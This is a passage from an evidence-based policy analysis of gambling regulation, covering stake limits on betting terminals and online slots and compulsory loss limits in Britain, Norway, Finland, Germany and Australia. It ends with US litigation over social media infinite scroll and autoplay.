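Campaigners had been pressing since 2013 for a much lower maximum stake on fixed-odds betting terminals (FOBTs). In April 2019 the government cut the maximum stake on FOBT roulette from £100 to £2. The campaign probably helped, but the cut took six years and required a change in the law.

Players could easily get around a £50 limit by playing for longer, but this is impractical at £2. Someone who used to bet £50 a spin for ten minutes would need more than four hours to stake as much at £2. Forrest and McHale had warned against assuming that a lower limit would fail just because the £50 rule had failed.

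The department expected the cut to reduce yield from the terminals by £980 million a year. RPC's *Gaming machines and social responsibility measures* (2018), an opinion by the committee that reviews the government's cost estimates, reports that the department assumed 40% of betting by the highest-staking players would continue at lower stakes, 50% would move to other gambling and 10% would stop. Across all players, the department expected the industry to recover about £440 million of the lost yield elsewhere, for a net loss of £540 million a year. These forecasts relied partly on a report that the bookmakers' trade body had commissioned.

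Before the cut, the terminals yielded about £1.8 billion a year, including from slots played on them. In the first three months of 2026, machines in the largest betting-shop businesses yielded £276 million, according to the Gambling Commission's *Market overview* (2026). At that rate, they would yield about £1.1 billion a year, nearly 40% less than the terminals did before the cut. The drop would be larger after adjusting for inflation.

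The comparison is rough because the later figure leaves out smaller bookmakers and the pandemic came in between. But GGB News' *Reduced Stakes Reduced Calls to Police from Bookies* reports that official figures published in the year after the cut already showed people losing significantly less on the machines. The stake limit is the most likely reason for that early drop, though some players will have moved to other products.

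The money people still lose on these machines probably comes largely from slots. In early 2026 the average session cost players £12.48 over 132 spins, or about 9.5p a spin. Roulette at the £2 maximum stake costs them 5.4p a spin on average, so games with a higher house edge must account for much of the losses.

**Shop closures.** Bookmakers and the Gambling Commission expected the lower limit to close shops. Two of the five small businesses that answered the government's consultation said they would have to close some of theirs. *Changes in land-based gambling premises in London, Great Britain, 2020–2025* (Blythe, 2026) reports that the number of betting shops in London fell from 1,313 to 1,239 over five years, a drop of about 6%. The counts begin 20 months after the limit was cut, so they miss the period when the cut should have had its most immediate effect. They also can't separate its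 later effects from those of the pandemic or the move to online gambling. They do show that most of the shops open in London in 2020 were still open in 2025.

Bookmakers called the police 1,803 times in 2019, down 38% from 2,907 in 2018, and campaigners credited the lower stakes. Earlier figures make this less convincing, because calls had also fallen sharply while the £100 limit was still in force. There were 4,060 calls in 2016, and GGB News says the 2019 figure was 23% lower than the 2017 one, which implies about 2,340 calls in 2017. Calls then rose again in 2018. The Gambling Commission said other causes had contributed to the 2019 fall, including lower crime, fewer shops and better links between shops and the police. The stake cut may have made shops calmer, but these figures can't establish that it did.

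The cut was meant to reduce harm, which is harder to measure than yield. One outside study estimated that FOBT players could be costing themselves, their families and their friends £1.5 billion. The department could not test the assumptions behind that estimate, so it put no monetary value on the policy's benefits. RPC pointed out that the yield operators lose is mostly a transfer to customers, who keep the money.

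### The 2021 ban on autoplay and celebrated losses

The next rules, which the Gambling Commission applied to online slots from the end of October 2021, banned autoplay, spins faster than 2.5 seconds, and turbo or "slam stop" features, which let players hurry the result. They also banned screens that run several slots at once, and sounds and lights that celebrate a loss as if it were a win. Games had to show players how long they had been playing and how much they had won or lost. The Independent's *Gambling companies ordered to slow down addictive online slot machines* reports that companies also had to stop letting customers cancel withdrawals, an option that had made it easy to gamble money they had decided to take out.

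These are clear corrections, and players can't switch the banned features back on.

The Gambling Commission reviewed the results in its 2023 *Assessment of online games design changes*. It concluded that people were playing less intensively, although slots were still becoming more popular. Players had not raised their stakes to make up for slower spins, and long sessions had become less common. Fewer people reported playing several slots at the same time. The Commission found no large shift to other products and no evidence that players had moved to illegal sites.

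However, players were no better at stopping when they intended to, and reports of gambling binges were stable. The Commission could not tell whether problem gambling had fallen, because the national health survey changed its methods between 2018 and 2021.

It also found no evidence that leisure gamblers enjoyed the games less, which suggests that they had not valued autoplay and turbo features much. But this doesn't show how the heaviest players felt, and their reactions would be the best evidence for telling rational addiction from present bias.

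The Gambling Commission acknowledged the assessment's serious limitations. Survey respondents had to recall 12 months of gambling, so some answers given after the ban described play from before it. The samples were often too small to examine people with gambling problems separately. Pandemic restrictions had also changed where people gambled and how much money they had.

Members of the Betting and Gaming Council, the industry's main trade body, had already removed many of the features that the rules later banned. Some people surveyed before the ban were therefore playing games that already complied, which would make the ban's effect look smaller. On the other hand, some companies had introduced their own maximum stakes, which may explain why players did not bet more per spin after the games slowed down.

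Flutter, a large gambling company, capped online slots at £10 a spin across all its brands in 2021. The government had begun reviewing gambling law in December 2020, which gave companies a reason to act before it forced them to. Voluntary changes like this one don't look like a market correction, since customers were not abandoning slots.

The Gambling Commission later extended the approach to other online games. According to the law firm Wiggin, it banned autoplay for all online gambling products and set a minimum of five seconds per game for casino games other than slots. It scheduled these and other changes in stages between August 2024 and February 2025.

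### The 2025 stake limits on online slots

British law still set no maximum stake for online slots after the 2021 rules, although it limited similar games in betting shops to £2 a spin. The government introduced an online limit of £5 a spin on 9 April 2025, and a lower limit of £2 for people aged 18 to 24 on 21 May.

DCMS's *Government response to consultation* (2024) explains that the government chose £5 to match the limit on casino slot machines, and set a lower limit for young adults because they had higher rates of problem gambling. In the public consultation, 44% of respondents chose a £2 limit for all adults, while nearly all the gambling companies and trade bodies wanted £10.

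The limit directly affects only a small part of play. About 20% of customers staked more than £5 at least once a year, but only 0.7% of those aged 25 and over did so on most of their spins. DCMS gives the share of all spins above £5 as 0.06% in one place and 0.6% in another. It still expected the two limits to cut slots yield by £166.2 million a year, or 5.2%, because those few spins involved large sums.

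Yield still rose. The table compares Gambling Commission figures for the largest online operators in January to March 2025, before either limit applied, with those for the same months of 2026, when both did.

| Online slots | January–March 2026 | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Gross gambling yield | £773 million | +12% |
| Spins | 25.1 billion | +7% |
| Average monthly active accounts | 4.8 million | +6% |
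| Sessions | 202 million | +18% |
| Sessions longer than an hour | 8.9 million | −12% |
| Yield per session | £3.82 (from £4.01) | −5% |
| Spins per session | 124 (from 136) | −9% |

The fall in yield per session is weak evidence that the limits worked. The last four rows seem to show people playing shorter and cheaper sessions, but the Commission warns that some operators had changed how they measure session length, which affects the comparison. If a company starts counting a 40-minute visit with a break in the middle as two sessions, it will report more sessions, with fewer spins and less money lost in each, even if nobody plays differently. The 18% rise in sessions may partly reflect such changes.

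Yield, spins and accounts don't depend on how a session is defined. Players lost an average of about 3.1p a spin (yield divided by spins), up from 2.9p a year earlier. Yield per active account rose by about 6%, though some of that will be inflation. Slots yield had also risen in the previous three months, by 10% to £788 million, its third record quarter in a row, according to the Gambling Commission's *Market impact data on gambling behaviour* (2026).

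The limits may have reduced yield even though it rose. If DCMS's forecast was right, yield would have grown by about 18% without them instead of 12%. Nobody can check this against a region without limits, because they covered the whole country. The totals also don't show whether people who used to bet £20 or £50 a spin, whom the policy was meant to protect, now lose less. Their losses could have fallen sharply while millions of others spent a little more.

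A better test would follow individual accounts. For example, researchers could compare customers just under 25, who have a £2 limit, with otherwise similar customers just over 25, who have a £5 limit. This would measure the effect of the lower limit on young adults, but not the effect of having a £5 limit instead of none.

The National Centre for Social Research (NatCen) is evaluating the stake limits along with several other recent gambling policies. Sutcliffe (2026), in *Evaluation update*, says that NatCen is using interviews, diaries, surveys and operator data, and that the Commission planned to publish a report by the end of 2026. He describes the expected results as "emerging insights" and says further monitoring will be needed. The Commission ended its quarterly series of operator data with the figures to March 2026.

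### Where players could go instead

Forrest and McHale found no sign that the £50 rule had pushed money into other games or online gambling. The £2 limit made the machines a poor substitute for £50 or £100 roulette, so a shift to other products became a greater concern.

Online roulette is an obvious alternative to the version that the law removed from betting shops. DCMS decided not to limit stakes on online games other than slots. It argues that companies can spot signs of harm more easily online because every customer has an account. Companies set their own maximum stakes, and the rules require only five seconds between games. At £100 every five seconds, the expected loss is £1,944 an hour, four times what it was on the old, slower terminals.

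There is little sign that the 2025 limits pushed slots players into betting shops or sports betting. Machine yield in betting shops barely changed in the year to early 2026, and the number of online bets on sports and other real events fell by 8%. Neither figure covers illegal sites, which gambling companies had warned would attract people who wanted higher stakes.

Between 2020 and 2025, London lost 74 betting shops but gained 23 arcades and 19 bingo venues, which can offer slots with the same £2 maximum stake and 2.5-second spins as betting shops. The total number of gambling venues fell across the city but rose slightly in its most deprived boroughs. Blythe did not test whether the stake cut caused any of these changes, but because the number of arcades grew, counting only betting shops would exaggerate the decline in places to gamble.

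### New machines from June 2027

The next set of rules will cover time and money as well as stakes. On 30 September 2026 the Gambling Commission confirmed new standards for machines in places such as betting shops, arcades and casinos. Evans (2026) reports in *Personal limits and real-time staff alerts to be mandatory* that new machines will require players to choose limits at the start of a session or accept the default, which can be no higher than 20 minutes and a net loss of £150. Players can raise these limits to as much as 60 minutes and £450, but they can't play without limits.

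A player who bets £2 every 2.5 seconds against a 4% house edge can expect to lose about £38 in 20 minutes. Most people who accept the default will therefore probably reach the time limit first, although a bad run could cost them £150 sooner. They may also be able to keep playing after reaching a limit. Vixio's *UK Commission Wants Mandatory Machine Deposit, Time Limits* reports that the Commission's original proposal let players continue after a break of at least 30 seconds while the machine alerted staff.

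Tupikova (2026), in *Gambling Commission Sets Limits for New Gaming Machines From June 2027*, reports that the standards also ban turbo and slam-stop features on new Category B machines, the class that includes betting-shop terminals. The machines must also show players their net position. According to the Gambling Commission, the limit-setting rule takes effect on 30 June 2027, and other parts of the package take effect in stages between March 2027 and October 2028.

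Existing machines are exempt, which gives operators a reason to keep them longer and lets players choose an old machine over a new one. Xiao and Park criticized a similar exemption for older video games.

A tax change will complicate before-and-after comparisons. *Healey Lifts Machine Games Duty To 25% In Budget* (2026) reports that the duty on higher-stake machines will rise from 20% to 25% in April 2027, and that the Betting and Gaming Council expects almost 9,000 job losses and some venue closures. A tax rise of the same size came just before the £50 rule in 2015 and made the rule's effect on revenue hard to isolate.

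This time, the exemption for existing machines could help researchers. Shops that install new machines early will pay the same tax as shops that still have old ones, so comparing the two would largely remove the effect of the tax. The comparison would be most reliable if the shops that got new machines first were chosen at random. If operators choose, they may start with their busiest shops or with those where they expect to lose the least.

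## Voluntary and mandatory loss limits on gambling machines

From June 2027, every player on a new gambling machine in Britain will have to accept a limit on time and money. Other places already have limits on machines or online games, optional in some and compulsory in others. Unlike an optional limit, a compulsory limit that stops play is a correction, because it gives everyone a stopping point, including people who didn't expect to need one.

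### How a limit stops play

Regulators call setting a limit before play starts pre-commitment. A full system works like this:

1. The player inserts a card or logs in to an account, so that the system knows whose losses to count.
2. The player chooses a limit, or the system applies a default. The law may also cap how high the limit can be.
3. The machine reports bets and wins to a central system, which keeps a running total.
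4. When the total reaches the limit, the machine either shows a warning or stops taking bets.
5. The total resets after a day, a week or a month. A player who wants a higher limit may have to wait before it takes effect.

A loss limit is binding only if the machine stops taking bets when the player reaches it, and it protects the player only where it applies. Belgium, for example, caps online deposits at €200 a week with each company, so somebody with accounts at five companies could deposit €1,000 a week. The European rules in this table come from *Limit-setting in online gambling* (Marionneau, Luoma and colleagues, 2025), as recorded in late 2024.

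| System | Is a limit compulsory? | Highest limit allowed | What the limit covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victoria's hotels and clubs | No | None | Any machine in the state, if the player uses the card |
| Crown Melbourne casino | Yes | Players choose their own | The casino's machines |
| Norway, state gambling company | Yes | Losses of 20,000 kroner (about €1,700) a month | All the company's games |
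| Finland, fast-paced online games | Yes | Losses of €500 a day and €2,000 a month | The state monopoly's games |
| Germany, online gambling | Yes | Deposits of €1,000 a month | All licensed companies |

Loss limits and deposit limits treat winnings differently. Suppose a player deposits €100, wins €200 and withdraws all €300. With a monthly deposit limit of €100, the player can't put any of it back until the next month. A monthly loss limit of €100 lets them keep playing until they have lost the €200 in winnings and the original €100.

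### Victoria's optional card

The Australian state of Victoria put an optional limit system called YourPlay on all its slot machines, which Australians call poker machines or pokies. Players could register for a card or pick up an anonymous one, then set limits on time or money. The machine alerted them when they reached a limit, but they could keep playing.

Whetton, O'Neil and colleagues (2019) found in *Evaluation of YourPlay* that the technology behind Victoria's voluntary scheme was reliable and that the project had kept to its budget. One venue manager told the evaluators that the system had been implemented successfully but had not been a success. In the 2017/18 financial year, players used the scheme's cards for only 0.01% of the money staked on machines in hotels and clubs, while voluntary schemes elsewhere had reached 0.8%, 1.2% and 13%. In Victoria, 170 venues recorded no use.

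Getting a card was surprisingly hard. Researchers posing as customers tried to sign up on 157 visits to hotels and clubs.

| Result of the visit | Visits |
|---|---|
| Working card with the requested limit | 24 |
| Working card, but not with the requested limit | 14 |
| Card that did not work | 31 |
| Only the venue's own loyalty card | 30 |
| No card | 58 |

The law required venues to offer YourPlay to anyone joining a loyalty scheme, but staff did so on only 31% of visits. On ten visits they discouraged the researcher from joining. Whetton and colleagues largely blamed the venues for YourPlay's low use. Hotels and clubs earn money from players' losses, so they had little reason to promote a card that might reduce them.

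The 0.01% figure is therefore poor evidence of how many gamblers want a limit. But even the most successful of the other voluntary schemes covered only 13% of the money staked.

Between 24% and 29% of YourPlay users surveyed said it made their limits easier to keep. Spending per session also fell as most people used their cards more often, but this could be because people who disliked being reminded of their spending stopped using the card. Setting up and running the system cost an estimated A$57.1 million over five years.

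### Asking every customer to set a limit

An online company can prompt every customer to set a limit without relying on bar staff. Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring (2019), in *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity*, tested such a prompt with 4,328 new slots customers in Finland. The site randomly assigned them to see the prompt at one of three moments or not at all, and the researchers followed their accounts for 90 days.

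| When the customer saw the prompt | Set a deposit limit | Limit-setters who later raised or removed it |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 6.5% | 40.6% |
| While registering | 45.0% | 31.4% |
| Before the first deposit | 38.8% | 29.2% |
| After the first deposit | 21.9% | 39.0% |

The prompt made customers much more likely to set a limit, but it did not measurably change how much they lost. This was also true of the most active tenth of players. The estimated effect was a slight reduction in losses, so a small benefit is possible.

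Many customers had little gambling to cut. Half of all customers gambled on three days or fewer, and more than a quarter never came back after their first day. Others could get around their limits by raising them after a seven-day wait or gambling on another site. The limits did sometimes block deposits, since about half of the people who set one after a prompt reached it at least once.

Customers who set a limit without a prompt lost more than those who did not. Heavier gamblers may be more likely to look for a limit, so simply comparing customers with and without limits can make limits look useless or even harmful. The random assignment in this trial avoids that problem.

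In late 2024, British online gambling companies had to offer customers daily, weekly and monthly limits, but customers did not have to set them. The Finnish trial suggests that getting more people to set limits would do little to reduce losses if they could choose any amount.

The wider research is also inconclusive. McAuliffe, Edson and colleagues (2021), in *Responsible product design to mitigate excessive gambling*, reviewed 86 studies of safety features and found no unambiguous evidence that any of the features worked. They also found signs that journals had favoured positive results. Marionneau and colleagues cite a Canadian study in which people who set binding limits cut their spending more than people who set limits they could exceed. But people who choose a binding limit may already be more determined to cut down.

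### Norway and Finland

Norway removed privately run slot machines in 2007, and the state-owned company Norsk Tipping introduced Multix terminals in 2008. These had less intense sounds and images than the old machines and did not take banknotes.

Leino and colleagues describe a system in which each player needed a personal card linked to their social security number. In 2010, the system locked out anyone who had lost 400 kroner in 24 hours or 2,200 kroner in a month. A player betting the maximum of 50 kroner at blackjack would reach the daily limit after losing eight bets in a row. The lock applied to every Multix terminal in the country, so moving to another shop didn't help. The system also imposed a ten-minute break after an hour of continuous play.

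The lock was hard to get past. Among more than 31,000 players in January 2010, the researchers found only one who had exceeded the monthly limit. That player lost 2,900 kroner while the database that checked losses was offline.

In 2016 Norsk Tipping began requiring customers to choose a maximum monthly loss across all its games, up to 20,000 kroner, according to Tørdal, Leino and Pallesen (2025), in *Loss Limits as a Predictor of Future Gambling Behavior*. In 2021 the government extended the requirement to Norsk Rikstoto, which runs betting on horse races. The 20,000-kroner cap is about nine times the monthly limit on Multix in 2010, but Norway has tighter loss limits for some products, such as 4,000 kroner a day and 7,500 kroner a month for online casino games.

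In a 2022 survey, 0.6% of Norwegians were problem gamblers and another 2.3% were at moderate risk. Gambling problems were less common than in a 2019 survey. Both surveys took place more than a decade after the old machines were removed, so they can't show what effect the removal had. The decline also can't be attributed to the 2021 rule for horse betting without ruling out other causes, such as the pandemic.

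Finland's €2,000 monthly loss cap on fast-paced online games is about three times Norway's cap for online casino games. A Finn who lost the maximum every month would lose €24,000 in a year, which many people could not afford. The cap prevents some catastrophic losses but still allows serious harm. Finland also blocks deposits between midnight and 6 am, which stops players from adding money late at night to try to win back their losses.

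### Limits too high to matter

A compulsory limit may do nothing if people can choose a very high one. Tørdal and colleagues studied this among 104,413 people who bet on horses with Norsk Rikstoto in both 2021 and 2023, comparing each person's last limit in 2021 with what happened two years later. Rikstoto estimated customers' risk of gambling problems with its own software.

| Monthly loss limit in 2021 (kroner) | Share of customers | Average loss in the whole of 2023 (kroner) | At moderate or high risk in 2023 |
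|---|---|---|---|
| Did not choose; default of 5,000 | 15.1% | 4,447 | 4.4% |
| Up to 5,000 | 67.1% | 3,063 | 2.0% |
| 5,001 to 12,000 | 6.6% | 17,338 | 20.2% |
| 12,001 to 20,000 | 11.0% | 40,173 | 46.0% |

(A further 0.3% had limits above 20,000 kroner, mainly because they could carry over unused allowances or reinvest winnings.)

The people at greatest risk tended to choose the limits that protected them least. Even the lowest limit in the last group allowed losses of about 144,000 kroner a year, more than three times what its members lost on average. Some of them probably hit their limits in bad months, but most of the time the limits were too high to stop them.

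This does not show that high limits cause gambling problems, because people who already bet heavily would naturally choose high ones. The risk scores are also partly circular, since Rikstoto's software uses changes to loss limits to calculate them. But the results suggest that a law requiring everybody to choose a limit will do little for the heaviest gamblers unless it also sets a low maximum.

The default limit may have more influence. Only 9.1% of Rikstoto's customers changed their limit in 2021, so a government could affect many people by setting a low default, while still allowing higher limits. But the heaviest gamblers, who have the most to lose, would be the most likely to raise it.

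### Crown Melbourne and card sharing

Crown Melbourne, Victoria's only casino, has required poker machine players to use a YourPlay card and have a limit since December 2023. A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, had investigated the casino in 2021. Hotels and clubs use the same technology, but their customers can play without it.

The system mostly stopped play when it should have. However, VGCCC's *Crown Melbourne censured* (2025), a notice from the state's gambling regulator, reports that 22 customers were able to keep playing after they reached their limits between December 2023 and July 2024. Another ten used cards linked to accounts not in their legal names. The regulator censured Crown but considered the breaches isolated and noted that the casino had increased monitoring and staff training.

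These numbers are small for about seven months of play at a large casino, though they include only detected cases. Borrowing a friend's card is hard to detect because the system records the play as the friend's, within the friend's limit. Linking cards to verified identities makes it harder to collect several cards, but it doesn't prevent lending. A casino could check faces against accounts, but this would reduce customers' privacy.

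A low number of breaches doesn't show that customers are losing less. The casino's revenue from the machines would be a better measure, but any fall would be difficult to interpret because Crown introduced the cards as part of wider reforms, and customers who disliked the cards could go to a hotel or club instead. Hotels and clubs hold about 91% of the permits to operate machines in Victoria, according to figures in the state parliamentary library's briefing *Gambling Legislation Amendment (Pre-commitment and Carded Play) Bill 2024* (Tonkin, 2025).

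### Where players go when a limit stops them

Germany tried to prevent players from getting around a deposit limit by moving to another company. Since 2021, a government database has tracked deposits so that nobody can pay in more than €1,000 a month across all licensed online gambling companies. *Attitude Towards Deposit Limits and Relationship with Their Account-Based Data* (Auer and Griffiths, 2022) combined a survey of 1,000 customers of a German slots site with records of their deposits there.

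Of these customers, 605 said they had reached the maximum, and 253 of them said they had kept gambling. Only 48, about 8% of the 605, said they had moved to companies that did not follow the German rules.

These answers are not very reliable. The site's records showed that only 76 of the 1,000 customers had ever deposited the full €1,000 there in a month. Some of the others may have reached the limit by using several sites, or confused the legal maximum with their own lower limit. The survey also appeared when people logged in to a site that followed the rules, so it missed anyone who had left for an illegal one and not come back. Actual displacement could be considerably higher.

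An earlier survey of 2,352 Norsk Tipping customers, which Auer and Griffiths summarize, found that very few gambled elsewhere after reaching their limits. This survey would also have missed people who had left Norsk Tipping altogether. Still, neither survey supports the industry's strongest warning, that most players who reach a limit will keep gambling at an illegal site.

### The burden on everyone else

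Compulsory limits inconvenience people who have no trouble controlling their gambling. Someone on holiday who wants to put A$10 into a poker machine has to get a card first. Some players also worry about the government watching what they do, and Whetton and colleagues recommended that Victoria address this concern in its publicity.

The card affects far more people than the limit does, because most gamblers under these systems have to identify themselves but are rarely stopped from playing. Two-thirds of Rikstoto's customers chose limits of 5,000 kroner or less, and only 7.6% of the German customers had reached the €1,000 maximum at the site.

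Most respondents also approved of the limits. In the German survey, 62% felt positive about the maximum and 21% felt negative. About four-fifths of the Norwegians felt positive about theirs. But people may approve more readily of a limit that doesn't restrict them. The Germans who opposed the maximum had deposited more money in the previous month than those who supported it.

Opposition from the heavier gamblers fits rational addiction better than present bias. But when customers were asked why they had set the personal limit the law required, more than twice as many said it helped them control their spending as said they had set it because they had to. Each explanation probably fits some gamblers, but a survey with a few broad questions can't show how many.

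### What countries can learn from one another

Norway is the most promising example of compulsory limits, but it is hard to copy or interpret. Within a few years, it removed the old machines, redesigned the games, closed the terminals at night, imposed breaks and introduced limits, so nobody can tell from the national figures how much the limits contributed. Norway might have achieved much of the same result with slower, duller machines and no limits, or with far fewer machines.

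Norway also has state monopolies, so a limit at one company can cover all legal gambling of one kind. In Britain or Australia, a limit at one company leaves players many legal alternatives. A shared system like Germany's could solve this by applying a limit across companies, but they would have to accept a rule that stops their highest-spending customers from spending more.

Comparisons between countries are also uncertain because surveys differ, as do how common gambling is and how easily people can reach illegal sites. Countries willing to impose strict limits may already have fewer heavy gamblers and gambling companies with less political influence. A government that introduced compulsory limits in some regions before others would provide a more informative comparison.

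### How Australia's reforms stalled

Victoria came close to running such a test. In November 2024, its government introduced a bill to extend compulsory cards and limits from the casino to hotels and clubs. In July 2025, it announced a three-month trial at all 43 venues with machines in Monash, Greater Dandenong and Ballarat. According to the Victorian Government's *New Trial To Help Prevent Gambling Harm* (2025), players would need a card, which they could get on the spot.

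However, the trial no longer required players to set limits. In Parliament of Victoria's *Poker machines* (2025), a record of questions to ministers, the gambling minister, Enver Erdogan, confirmed that players would have to use a card but could choose whether to set a limit. Katherine Copsey, a member of parliament, objected that this would almost guarantee low use of limits and produce little useful evidence. Erdogan argued that the trial would test the technology and give players more control.

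Copsey was right that the trial could not show what compulsory limits do. But it could answer whether unhelpful staff were the main reason for low use, which YourPlay had left open. If everybody has a working card and few people set a limit, staff can't be the main reason. Erdogan promised a thorough evaluation, but the government does not appear to have published any results by December 2026.

Campaigners had lost patience by the time the trial began. In *Alliance pulls support for Vic pokies trial* (2025), the Alliance for Gambling Reform argued that Victoria did not need a trial because Crown had been using the technology for more than 18 months. It also complained that the government had given no timetable for extending the rules statewide. Victoria has a financial interest in the machines, which brought in A$1.4 billion in tax in 2024, according to PubTIC's *mandatory carded play returns*.

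New South Wales dropped its plan for compulsory cards. In August 2026 its government announced that it would spend two years upgrading the system that monitors machines, after which venues could introduce player accounts "at their discretion", according to Inside State Government's *New gaming reforms to cash in on facial recognition*. A critic quoted by News Of The Area (2026) said that compulsory accounts with default limits had been central to an expert panel's plan, and that the government had now "parked" them. Victoria's experience with YourPlay suggests that few venues will promote limits voluntarily.

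Tasmania retreated furthest. It had planned a compulsory card with preset loss limits, and in 2022 a minister formally directed the state's gambling regulator to introduce it. In January 2026 the government abandoned the card for hotels and clubs amid industry pressure, according to SoloAzar's *Tasmania Introduces New Gambling Harm Measures as Cashless Card Reform Is Abandoned* (2026). Gaming rooms would instead have to close for seven hours a day, up from four, and venues would use facial recognition to keep out people who had asked to be banned. The treasurer, Eric Abetz, said, "Our focus is to reduce red tape and regulation, not personal freedoms" (Tasmanian Government (2026)).

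On the same day, the government published a report it had commissioned from the consultancy Deloitte, which estimated that the card would have cut players' gambling spending by 23% to 46%. Tasmanian Times' *New EGM harm minimisation measures implemented in Tasmania* (2026) reproduces the report's main findings. The estimate allows for players moving some of their money to other kinds of gambling, but it comes from a model and depends on assumptions about how players would react. Deloitte also expected the economy to gain more jobs elsewhere than it lost at venues. The government gave up the card even though its consultants had concluded that it would reduce harm and help the economy.

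Parts of the replacement package may increase gambling. It lets venues install cash machines and lets players use printed tickets to move credit between poker machines. The regulator warned that ticket systems like this can raise spending by up to 20%, according to AAP's *Pokies reforms slammed as ‘backwards’ by regulator*. Abetz replied that every other Australian state and territory already allowed tickets, and that players could load only A$100 into a machine at a time.

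The Australian Capital Territory, which includes Canberra, is instead moving toward mandatory limits. ACT Labor promised compulsory accounts with limits before an election, and the territory introduced a bill in October 2026. The bill would require every poker machine player to have a verified account and a loss limit, and would ban cash machines from venues (Tupikova, 2026, *ACT Bill Would Make Pokies Cashless and Ban ATMs at Venues*).

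New South Wales surrounds the territory, so Canberra's gamblers could avoid the limits by driving across the border. Tonkin recounts that the territory legalized poker machines in 1976 partly because its residents were already crossing into New South Wales to play them. If the bill passes, researchers could measure displacement by comparing spending at venues just over the border with spending at similar venues farther away, which would be much better than asking players where they went.

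## Courts and regulators on infinite scroll and autoplay

Governments can make loss limits a condition of a slot machine operator's licence, but social media companies don't need a licence to run a feed. In the United States, people who wanted to change infinite scroll and autoplay mostly had to sue, and the law gave companies strong defences. Several lawsuits ended in 2026 with verdicts, court orders and a very large settlement. That same year, the European Commission accused TikTok and Meta of breaking the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks that their design creates.

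### What each kind of legal finding proves

| Stage | Who decides | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Nobody yet | What one side alleges |
| Ruling that a case can go to trial | A judge | The law allows the claim, or the evidence could support either side |
| Civil verdict | A jury | Enough jurors thought the claim more likely true than not |
| Judgment after a trial without a jury | A judge | The same, with written reasons that outsiders can check |
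| Settlement | The two sides | What the company will pay and do, but not whether the claims were true |
| Preliminary finding by the European Commission | The investigator | The case that the company now has to answer |

Before a jury reaches a verdict, the company can cross-examine witnesses and present its own experts. But the jury decides whether the company broke a particular law, often in a case about one person. It doesn't measure a feature's effect on the average user, which an experiment can do.

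### Suing over design instead of content

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields internet companies from legal responsibility for what their users post. Companies also argue that choosing and ordering posts is speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution, like a newspaper's choice of articles. A family that blamed a child's illness on videos the child had watched would therefore have struggled to win in court.

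Plaintiffs got around these defences by arguing that the product was dangerous whatever it showed. An endless feed, for example, can keep a child awake even if it shows only football clips. In *Lemmon v. Snap*, an important precedent, a federal appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed how fast the user was travelling, after their sons died in a high-speed crash. Snap had built the filter itself, so the claim did not depend on anything a user had posted. PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* (2026) reports that a New Mexico judge relied partly on this case when he rejected Meta's Section 230 defence. The highest court in Massachusetts had reached the same conclusion in April 2026.

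State governments also sued Meta over its own statements. The federal court handling the states' cases ruled that Meta's alleged campaign to deceive the public about addiction fell readily within state laws against deception (order available from FindLaw). Section 230 is less of an obstacle to these claims because Meta made the statements itself.

Design is hard to separate from content. An endless feed does harm only in combination with the posts in it, because people would not keep scrolling through posts that bored them. Companies raised this difficulty repeatedly at trial, and courts faced it again when deciding what to order.

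### The Los Angeles verdict

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a 20-year-old woman known in court as KGM. She had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and she testified that as a child she was on social media "all day long" (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*). She said she became addicted and that this worsened her mental health problems. Her lawyers blamed endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. The court told jurors to disregard the content of the posts and videos she had seen.

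Her main claim was negligence, meaning that the companies failed to take reasonable care and that this failure was a substantial factor in harming her. Meta pointed to her turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. But a substantial factor does not have to be the only cause, so Meta could lose even if both points were true.

YouTube argued that it was more like television than a social network, and that the plaintiff had averaged about one minute a day on Shorts, its endless feed of short videos, since its launch in 2020. But she was about 14 by then and had been using YouTube for some eight years, so the figure is poor evidence about her childhood.

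The jury found that Meta and YouTube knew their platforms were dangerous to minors, or likely to be, and failed to give adequate warning. It awarded the plaintiff $3 million in compensatory damages, assigning 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. It then recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, $2.1 million from Meta and $900,000 from YouTube (Mealey's, *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube*, 2026). For punitive damages, California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, a higher standard than for the rest of the case. Nine of the 12 jurors had to agree on each claim, and two consistently sided with the companies.

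The verdict shows that ordinary people who heard both sides for about a month thought the design was careless. It is much weaker evidence about infinite scroll or autoplay in particular, because the jury did not have to separate their effects from those of notifications, and it may be impossible to do so. The psychologist Sonia Livingstone argues that evidence for each feature will look weaker when researchers test it alone, because the harm comes from the combination (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*).

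The jury awarded $6 million but did not order either company to change its product. Meta earned about that much from advertising every 13 minutes that spring. The thousands of similar lawsuits still pending were a larger threat, since a thousand awards of that size would cost $6 billion. A verdict that a company failed to warn users also gives it a reason to add a warning, which is cheaper than redesigning a feed and would leave the feature in place.

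TikTok and Snap, which owns Snapchat, settled with KGM before the trial for undisclosed sums. The trial judge refused Meta and YouTube a new trial in June, and both companies filed appeals in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). A higher court could still decide that the case was really about content.

### What New Mexico won and what the judge refused

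A jury in Santa Fe had reached a verdict against Meta one day earlier, in a lawsuit by the state of New Mexico. It found 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, which came to $375 million. The state had accused Meta of making false public statements about safety while knowing that its products facilitated the sexual exploitation of children, as Hendrix (2026), in *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*, explains. The verdict therefore concerned deception and child safety more than the mechanics of the feed. (A separate order in October 2026 for Meta to pay the state $25 billion concerned deception about privacy and content moderation, according to Scripps News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026).)

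The second phase, which Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard without a jury in May, dealt with the design of the feed. The state argued that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance, a legal category for harms to a whole community, such as pollution. It asked him to ban several features, including autoplay, according to KVIA's *$375 Million landmark verdict against Meta; judge rejects request to postpone trial* (2026).

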